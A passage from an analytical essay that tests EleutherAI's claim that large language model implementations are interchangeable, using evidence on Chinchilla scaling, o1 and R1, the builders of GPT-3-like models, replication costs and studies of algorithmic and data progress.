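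Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. It was also much cheaper to run and fine-tune because it was smaller.

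*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt using partly reconstructed data, later showed that one of the analysis's three estimation methods gave results inconsistent with the other two, and that its confidence intervals were far too narrow. The advice to scale model and data together still held, but it applies only to getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may sensibly train a smaller model for longer, so that it costs less to run.

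Cottier estimated that following the new rule cuts the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of about three. With a third of GPT-3's compute, the rule gives a model of roughly 30 billion parameters trained on 590 billion tokens. EleutherAI was closer to this ratio of tokens to parameters than most of the large laboratories, having trained GPT-NeoX-20B on about 24 tokens per parameter and released it a month before the Chinchilla paper appeared. In theory, a group with about twice the compute used for GPT-NeoX-20B could now have matched GPT-3.

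This counts against the idea that feasibility was the main secret and the rest was interchangeable engineering. For almost two years, some of the best-funded laboratories in the world knew that scaling worked but used about three times as much compute as they needed for the results they got. The GPT-3 paper had helped to spread the mistake, since other developers copied its proportions. These laboratories had the engineering skill to scale but lacked a better method, which has no clear place in EleutherAI's two-part division.

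DeepMind found the Chinchilla rule through hundreds of its own experiments and could have published it without releasing any weights, so Chinchilla does not show that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B helped those laboratories. Cottier ranked algorithmic insights as what developers should be most careful about publishing, ahead of data, trained models, software tools and training code. This ranking supports EleutherAI's view that the weights of a model behind the frontier give leading laboratories little, but it also means that important insights continued after GPT-3.

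### A second case: OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The GPT-3 paper reported a result and described the method fairly fully, so it is hard to say how much the result alone would have helped others. OpenAI provided a cleaner test in September 2024, when it showed o1, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, without publishing a method that others could follow. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of the same kind that performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and an account of how it was trained.

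OpenAI had disclosed that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. It had also shown that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the way it scored the answers, and it hid the full reasoning text from users. Competitors therefore knew the general approach and that it worked, but had to figure out the rest themselves.

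*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from its own general language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated) explains that this training used no human examples of reasoning. Simple rules scored each output on whether the final answer matched the known one, whether program code ran correctly, and whether the output followed the required format.

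The learning algorithm, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. If an attempt has reward r, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and four are right and score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The right attempts have the larger advantage because they are rare. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

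R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. To fix this, the team built R1 in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, again with rule-based scores, and added a reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.
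4. They applied reinforcement learning again, to all kinds of requests, using a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Nobody could have worked out any of these stages from o1's test scores. DeepSeek's researchers also reported that two more elaborate approaches had failed, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps. They had to find out for themselves that simply scoring the final answer worked better.

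DeepSeek's speed is good evidence that a demonstration can be enough for a developer that is already strong. DeepSeek had its own large base model, the hardware to train it and a team that knew reinforcement learning. It had published GRPO in work on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1. So DeepSeek was already working on the problem, much as DeepMind may have been in 2020, and it may have learned from o1 mainly that a bigger effort would be worthwhile. We can't tell from the dates how long R1 would have taken without o1.

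These cases also don't show that OpenAI gained nothing by keeping o1's method secret. DeepSeek took four months to follow o1 without a published method, while DeepMind, which had one, took seven months to surpass GPT-3 with Gopher. But far more companies could train large models in 2024 than in 2020, and training a reasoning model on top of an existing base model is a smaller job than training a model like Gopher from scratch. The R1 paper gave developers without DeepSeek's experience a working method, which OpenAI had not published for o1, and the weights gave them a model they could run without having to train their own.

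## How many groups built their own models, and what did it take?

Black and colleagues called implementations interchangeable because many groups had built large language models in the two years after GPT-3. The number of groups supports this claim only if they worked independently and their models were about as good as GPT-3.

### The models of 2020 to 2022

Cottier looked for every model up to September 2022 that met his definition of GPT-3-like, and found 13, including GPT-3. The table lists them by the date they became public. The compute figures for GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of AI models. "At least 1" means only that the model passed Cottier's threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

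| Public from | Model | Developer | Country | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | United States | 3.1 | No |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | About 5 | No |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | At least 1 | No |
| September 2021 | LaMDA-PT | Google | United States | At least 1 | No |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | 8.6 | No |
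| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 3.5 | No |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | United Kingdom | About 5.9 | No |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | China | Similar to GPT-3 | No |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | United Kingdom | About 5.9 | No |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | United States | 25 | No |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | United States | At least 1 | On application |
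| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | France, with others | At least 1 | Yes |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | China | At least 1 | On application |

Inspur reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days for Yuan 1.0, which is 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP (4,095 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 86,400 seconds). Chinchilla's figure comes from the formula C = 120 × N², where N is its 70 billion parameters, and Gopher used the same compute. HyperCLOVA's figure is the least certain. One database puts it at about 0.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Naver's own parameter and token counts give 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and Cottier settled on 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier warned on the cover sheet of his database that it was incomplete and did not always use the most reliable sources.

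The twelve models after GPT-3 came from ten developers or partnerships in six countries. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, so nine is a fairer count of independent builders. Leahy had much less evidence when he wrote his post in June 2021, because HyperCLOVA was the only one of the twelve models that the public knew about. When the appendix appeared in April 2022, the public knew about nine of them.

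Outsiders could not download the weights of any of those nine models. For two years, a growing number of companies could build a model like GPT-3, but nobody else could get one. This fits EleutherAI's argument well, which depends on such models being easy for rich organisations to produce and hard for everyone else to obtain.

Counts that use looser definitions are higher. SCSP's *LLMs Tracker* (2023), from a US policy think tank, lists about 30 large models between January 2021 and March 2022, but only about a quarter of them meet Cottier's definition. The rest include fine-tuned versions of other models and sparse models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

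Parameter counts can also be a poor guide to performance. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, used them as a rough guide and pointed to PanGu-α, a model by Huawei and several partners, as larger than GPT-3. PanGu-α has 207 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. That took 6 × (2.07 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰), or about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Cottier was 90% confident that PanGu-α was clearly less capable than GPT-3, and left it off his list. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, an early survey of these models, also warned that the larger ones were not necessarily better.

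The builders also relied on shared code, which made them less independent of one another. Nvidia had published Megatron and Microsoft had published DeepSpeed, and the teams behind Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all used both libraries extensively. Sid Black told Cottier that the libraries were frustrating to work with, but that Megatron was very fast and he was glad to have it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to share its code, since people who find it easier to train large models buy more of its processors. One team's implementation could therefore substitute for another's partly because both contained the same code. This shows that a new team could take much of its implementation from published code, but it is weaker evidence that each team could have written its own.

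### Who the builders were

In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model built in the first two years after GPT-3 came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, either alone or with academics, a state body or both. He knew of none built solely by academics, very small companies, independent groups or government laboratories.

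The companies differed greatly in size. Naver had assets of about $13 billion, so a training run costing a few million dollars was a small investment. AI21 Labs had raised only $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, so the model was a major commitment.

Academics did much of the work on BLOOM and GLM-130B, but BLOOM also had company and state backing. BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers from many institutions, produced BLOOM. Hugging Face, a company that had raised about $40 million, started the project and led the development, and French state agencies granted computing time worth about $3.4 million.

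GLM-130B came from a university group, but Zhipu.AI, a Chinese start-up, paid for the computing. According to Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B* (2022), the group received this sponsorship on 26 April 2022 and began training ten days later. It used 768 processors across 96 servers, while EleutherAI had 96 processors in total. The Tsinghua group could start so quickly because it had already got its code to run on several kinds of hardware, which it called "frankly, a surprising achievement".

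A list of finished models is also poor evidence of how often people fail. Cottier knew of only two organisations that explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3 and came anywhere near it. Meta succeeded, and in his judgement EleutherAI did not. When he asked Leahy about other attempts, Leahy named two, neither of which had matched GPT-3. Most of the other builders wanted a large model of their own, often in another language, and did not have to match an existing one. Cottier also thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had built models in secret, though he knew of none.

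### What GPT-3 and its copy cost

OPT-175B is the best model to compare with GPT-3 because Meta copied GPT-3's size. These are Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets where he gave them.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All compute, including tests and failed runs | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
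| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final training run cost about one-seventh as much as OpenAI's. Cottier attributed this mainly to better hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 processor, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used, and by 2022 the two cost about the same to rent. He thought published methods and free software also made the job easier. Most of the fall in cost would therefore have happened even if nobody had released a language model.

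Cottier calculated both totals by assuming that the full cost of a project's compute is two to five times the cost of its final run, a range he based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. The totals therefore can't show whether a second team needs fewer experiments than the first. If OpenAI needed many more experiments than Meta did, the true gap is wider than the table suggests.

Cottier estimated that an average project of this kind spent about $1.7 million on salaries and roughly 16 times as much on compute, although his interval for that ratio runs from 3 to 81. He also estimated that collecting the raw text for GPT-3's training data would cost about $660,000.

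### How far money can replace skill

The price of a model also depends on who is training it. An experienced team wastes less of its hardware's speed and needs fewer trial runs. Cottier put this into a simple model, in which the compute budget for the whole project is

B = P × K × D / U

P is the cost of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations at ordinary cloud prices if the processors always ran at full speed, about $816,000 in 2022. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run. D is the fraction of the ordinary cloud price the team pays, which is lower for teams that own their hardware. U is utilisation, the fraction of the processors' theoretical speed the team achieves.

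Applied to three teams that Cottier described, the formula gives these budgets for replicating GPT-3:

| Team | K | D | U | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory with its own hardware | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| A start-up with four engineers, each with a year's experience of large models | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them, renting hardware | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

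Cottier estimated that the least experienced team needs almost nine times the budget of the leading laboratory. He chose his values because they seemed roughly right, and was 70% confident in the general picture, to within a factor of two. In the Rethink Priorities summary, he estimated the cost at about $2 million for the strongest three to seven laboratories and $10 million for a small team, with wide intervals around both.

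If this is about right, a rich company that lacks skill can still build a model by spending more on inefficient training and failed attempts. Four people without a sponsor can't do this because they lack money as well. The choice of implementation then matters little to groups that can afford the difference, and everyone else needs a sponsor or weights that someone else has trained.

EleutherAI did much better than the formula would predict for a group of volunteers. It reached 117 trillion operations per second on processors with a theoretical maximum of 312 trillion, a utilisation of 0.375. Only a third of its compute went on preliminary work, so K was about 1.5, and CoreWeave provided the hardware. Biderman told Cottier that the team had already trained several models, including GPT-J, and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also that it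 had "probably got a bit lucky". EleutherAI therefore gained some of its implementation knowledge through practice and private conversations, and a later team could not get all of that by downloading its code.

### What missing code, data and settings cost

OpenAI did not publish the code it used to train GPT-3. Cottier estimated that if it had, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (90% interval of one to six months), and Meta would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner (90% interval of one to six weeks). He thought a lack of large datasets, and of code to turn raw text into training data, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks.

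OpenAI published its main training settings. Cottier estimated that publishing all the settings of a GPT-3-like model saves 8% of the compute cost of replicating it (with an interval of 1% to 20%), or about $440,000 for GPT-3. EleutherAI used OpenAI's settings to choose its own. Cottier estimated that this saved EleutherAI one month in his summary but two weeks in his longer account, so these numbers are rough.

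By these estimates, the weaker team lost about four times as much time to the missing code. A company like Meta already has some of this code and has engineers who can write the rest quickly, so a release saves it less work. The leading developers had complete private codebases, and Cottier was 90% confident that training code published a year or more after a model speeds up their next release by no more than a month. With code, as with weights, a recipient gains only what it would not have had without the release.

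The delays at EleutherAI and Meta were similar, though, as a share of each project's length. EleutherAI worked on its code for about 14 months, from December 2020 to February 2022, so two months is about 14% of that. Meta's logbook covers about 11 weeks, and two weeks is about 18% of it. Most of EleutherAI's contributors also worked far less than full-time, so measuring their delay in months overstates the work it involved. Cottier's estimates therefore support the view that weaker teams save more time, but not that they save a larger share of their effort. The time may still matter more to them, since a volunteer group on borrowed hardware can more easily disband during a long delay than a company can.

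Published code and settings are not enough on their own either. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that every company's hardware is somewhat different and that designing the training around it is important. Black and colleagues warned that their architecture and data differed enough from GPT-3's that the settings they had borrowed were almost certainly no longer the best.

Even so, a team can get some details wrong without harm. In each layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, two computations run side by side, each on rescaled input. Black and colleagues meant the two to share a single rescaling step, but a coding mistake gave each its own. They noticed too late in training to restart. In later experiments with small models, they found that the mistake made no difference to performance.

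### How good were the copies?

Cottier judged that EleutherAI had failed to achieve its founding goal of replicating GPT-3, because GPT-NeoX-20B performs worse. The model also falls below the 10²³ FLOP threshold, both by Cottier's compute estimate of 0.93 × 10²³ and by the 0.57 × 10²³ that its number of tokens implies. Biderman told Cottier that the team was "quite compute-constrained" and could not test as much as it should have.

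A lack of compute kept EleutherAI from reaching its original goal by February 2022, but after that it also had good reasons to stop at 20 billion parameters. Meta announced OPT-175B three months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, and BLOOM soon followed, so researchers no longer needed EleutherAI to supply a model of GPT-3's size. The Chinchilla results had also made a model with 175 billion parameters look like a poor use of compute.

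Meta came much closer with OPT-175B, which was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across the 14 benchmarks with scores for both models. Cottier counted a model as a replica if it was within 2% of the original, so OPT-175B only just qualified. He admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and with a slightly stricter one, nobody would have replicated GPT-3 by the time he finished his search.

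The 2% gap between OPT-175B and GPT-3 is hard to interpret, because a different selection of tests could have made OPT-175B look equal or clearly worse. The comparison used 14 benchmarks, while *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had reported results on 42 datasets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which set out a broader way of testing such models, stressed that the field still had no common standard for evaluating them.

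Cottier described BLOOM as similar to GPT-3 but not a replica. In November 2022, when BLOOM was already free to download, he was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3. Its developers reported scores higher than GPT-3's by about one percentage point on MMLU, four on LAMBADA and nine on a reduced version of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Cottier suspected that they had picked favourable tests, but he still thought GLM-130B was better overall.

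Even some of the richest companies that built their own models did not clearly match GPT-3. Google's LaMDA-PT, with 137 billion parameters, probably performed worse, and Cottier was only 50% confident that Naver's HyperCLOVA was as capable.

Models of similar size and design can also have different strengths, so a user who needs a particular strength may not be able to swap one for another. In tests by Black and colleagues, adding five worked examples to the input raised GPT-NeoX-20B's average score by 0.060, but raised that of Facebook's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model by only 0.018. GPT-NeoX-20B was also better at arithmetic, but much worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Black and colleagues suspected that the training data explained the gains from examples and the arithmetic results, but they could not explain the HellaSwag result.

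Overall, this evidence counts only mildly against interchangeability. Well-funded teams that tried to reach GPT-3's level mostly reached it or came close, but that level was fixed while the best models kept improving. When Meta roughly matched GPT-3 in May 2022, GPT-3 was two years old, and Google had published the much stronger PaLM a month earlier.

### Builders at the scale of GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts five models of any kind trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that probably passed the threshold. Cottier had guessed that about 20 more organisations would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if skill was an obstacle, and about 100 if it wasn't. These counts don't show which guess was closer, because one developer may train many models.

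By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Twelve companies in four countries developed them. The first, GPT-4, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

| Developer | Country | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Meta | United States | 2 |
| xAI | United States | 2 |
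| Inflection | United States | 2 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu.AI | China | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 |
| Mistral | France | 2 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models, so "over 30 models" suggests more developers than there were. Still, new developers kept entering at about the same pace. In the 27 months after the GPT-3 paper, ten other developers or partnerships produced a model at roughly that scale. In the 27 months after GPT-4 came out, eleven other companies produced one at roughly GPT-4's scale, although they needed far more compute.

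The list is approximate. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests on models with known compute. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that might have passed the threshold. But a model listed because of its scores is still good evidence of interchangeability, since it shows that another company reached similar performance.

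A list based on compute misses developers who built strong models with less compute. DeepSeek, for example, is not among the twelve, although its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1.

All twelve are companies, as Cottier's pattern would predict. By 2025 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, well above the $10 million he had in mind, and spending on the largest was growing 2.4-fold a year (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Models*). A well-funded newcomer could still enter the field quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 it had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 processors, using about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's compute.

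Development of large models has also become concentrated in fewer countries. In 2025, Epoch AI found that more than half of the known models trained with over 10²³ FLOP came from the United States and a quarter from China. The writer Dror Poleg's dashboard, which charts Epoch AI's list of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

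Some companies with money and hardware did not train a model at this scale. Amazon had no model among the 33. It trained its Titan model on 13,760 processors in 2023, but used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute. Microsoft had none either, although Epoch AI counted it among the companies with enough hardware. It may have chosen not to train one because it could already use OpenAI's models through their partnership.

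OpenAI had a disappointment of its own with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the model used about three times GPT-4's compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes it as "widely seen as disappointing", because the extra compute improved it less than people expected. OpenAI had more experience of training such models than almost anyone, so a lack of ordinary engineering skill is unlikely to explain the result.

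## How much do undisclosed training methods matter?

EleutherAI treated implementations as interchangeable. If that is right, two developers with the same training compute should produce models of about the same quality. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined this with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They concluded that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, but that below it developers differ greatly in how much they get out of their compute.

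### How the study separates compute from methods

The study compares models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and takes training compute from the usual formula, C = 6 × N × D. It then fits this equation to all 809 models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which suits a score that can't exceed 100%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A score of 50% would rise to about 69%, and a score of 90% to about 95%.

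The period effect is how much the whole field improved at a given level of compute. The developer effect is how much better one developer's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. Mertens and colleagues call this the "secret sauce", and it can come from better data, fine-tuning, good engineering or distillation. The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

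Log-odds are hard to picture, so the study converts each effect into a compute-efficiency factor M, the multiple of compute that would raise the score by the same amount. For an effect e,

0.789 × log₁₀(M × C) = 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + e

The terms in C cancel, which leaves

M = 10^(e / 0.789)

The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692, measured against October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. A developer in the earlier period would have needed that many times as much compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the improvement averages roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the effect for the months in between was already 0.702, so the study shows no sign of shared progress after the middle of 2024.

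The same conversion works for developers:

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Factor M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | About 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | About 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | About 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | About 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | About 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | About 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | About 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | About 6 |
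| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | About 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | About 2.3 |

The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to be very useful. If we treat the 0.789 as exact, a 95% interval for OpenAI's factor runs from roughly 0.2 to 550. DeepSeek's effect is not statistically significant either. We therefore learn least from the study about the companies that guard their methods most closely. Its clearest results are for Nvidia, Microsoft and 01.AI.

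Models from the same developer also differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a test of competition mathematics, it is 186 times as efficient. Specialisation explains some of this gap, since a model tuned for one subject may do badly on a general test. But the gap also suggests that a company with good methods cannot count on the same benefit from them each time.

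### At the frontier and below it

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. By their figures, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. They attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90%.

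To measure progress below the frontier, they looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 reached that score with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10^21.4, a fiftieth as much. The lower compute should have lowered the score by 1.4 in log-odds, but progress shared across developers added 0.7 and Nvidia's advantage over Google added 0.8. When small developers were included, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold.

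These two findings bear on different parts of EleutherAI's argument. If compute mostly determines results at the frontier, a leading laboratory has little to gain from another team's implementation, as Black and colleagues said. Below the frontier, implementations clearly differ in how much compute they need. A company that could afford GPT-NeoX-20B's training run might need many times more compute than a skilled rival to get the same result, so it would gain a good deal from learning the rival's methods.

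### Doubts about the compute figures

The result for the frontier depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues took the figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. They put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it used three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a sixtieth of the first figure. With the lower figure and the same coefficient, extra compute would add 1.5 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would then account for 60% of the improvement and still be the largest factor, but methods could explain much more of the improvement than they could under the higher figure.

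The study includes a second analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures, in which DeepSeek-V3 is the best late model and compute is still the main source of progress. But the study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, is what the formula gives if N is the model's full 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth as much. With the smaller figure, extra compute would explain only about a quarter of the gain over Llama 2 70B, and DeepSeek would look more efficient than the factor of 2.3 suggests. These corrections are rough, because better data would also change the coefficients, but both reduce the share of progress attributed to compute.

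The figures below the frontier have a similar problem. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only that training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the researcher Anson Ho, explains that leaving out the larger model's training makes distillation look like a big gain in efficiency. It gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho also mentions Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what synthetic data (text written by other models) can do. So part of the factor of about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia probably reflects access to a stronger model, which is not quite the same as a secret method.

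In addition, only 122 of the 809 models come from major developers, and many of the others are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

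### Other estimates of progress in methods

Researchers usually call falling compute requirements "algorithmic progress", although better data can cause them too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and found that it rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the best models, capability at constant compute grew by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

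exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging across the three families from no improvement to a factor of 50. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a frontier driven 80 to 90% by compute. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, of which 0.297, a little over half, came without extra compute. Some of the disagreement comes from reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues excluded and which account for all frontier advances after October 2024 in this data. Distillation should not explain the result, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

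In his later essay, Ho estimated the improvement at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. Published estimates for the main stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, developers rarely disclose their compute, and one of his own papers had assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good. As a simpler check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI trained with about the same compute and that does much better on MMLU. This implies a 2-fold to 5-fold improvement a year, close to the rate of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found.

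Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made language models more compute-efficient. An earlier analysis had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without various improvements from those years, and the ones they tested ​combined to give a gain of less than 10-fold. Neil Thompson co-authored both this paper and the study by Mertens and colleagues.

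They traced most of the rest to two changes that help more as models get bigger. One was the replacement of LSTMs, an older type of network, by the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. The other was the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data. At the compute levels of 2023, they estimated these factors:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
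|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at any size | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be about 20. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that developers with a lot of compute have gained more from new methods than those with little. This need not conflict with the finding that methods matter most below the frontier, because the two papers measure different things. By late 2022, when the set of 809 models begins, nearly everyone already used transformers, and the remaining differences were more in data, fine-tuning and distillation.

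One result from Mertens and colleagues supports the idea that large models gain more. When they split the major developers' models at the median level of compute, the larger half had a compute coefficient of 0.467 and a period effect of 0.799. This converts to a factor of 10^(0.799 / 0.467), or about 51, for shared progress. For the smaller half, the factor is 1.7, which is indistinguishable from no progress. With 61 models in each half, neither figure is reliable, but they do not suggest that shared methods matter less for large models.

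The main weakness of the LSTM work is its small scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended the trend to more than 10²² FLOP, about a hundred thousand times as much compute. But if they are roughly right, the two most valuable changes of the decade were never secret for long, because Google and DeepMind published them. EleutherAI saw the field in much the same way, with methods that were public but fully benefited only developers with enough compute.

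### How much of it is data

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that developers have mainly become better at choosing and producing training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a version of this claim. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

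EleutherAI's own contributions did poorly. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, a 2019 dataset, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP GPT-NeoX's training recipe did slightly worse than GPT-2's. Patel and Han suspected noise in the second result. The Pile includes program code, patents and scientific papers, which are little help on simple questions in English. Patel and Han's models used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and they expected the Pile to do better at larger scales because OpenWebText is so small. The experiment is weak evidence about EleutherAI's methods at full size, but it gives no reason to think that a leading laboratory would have found the Pile or the recipe especially valuable.

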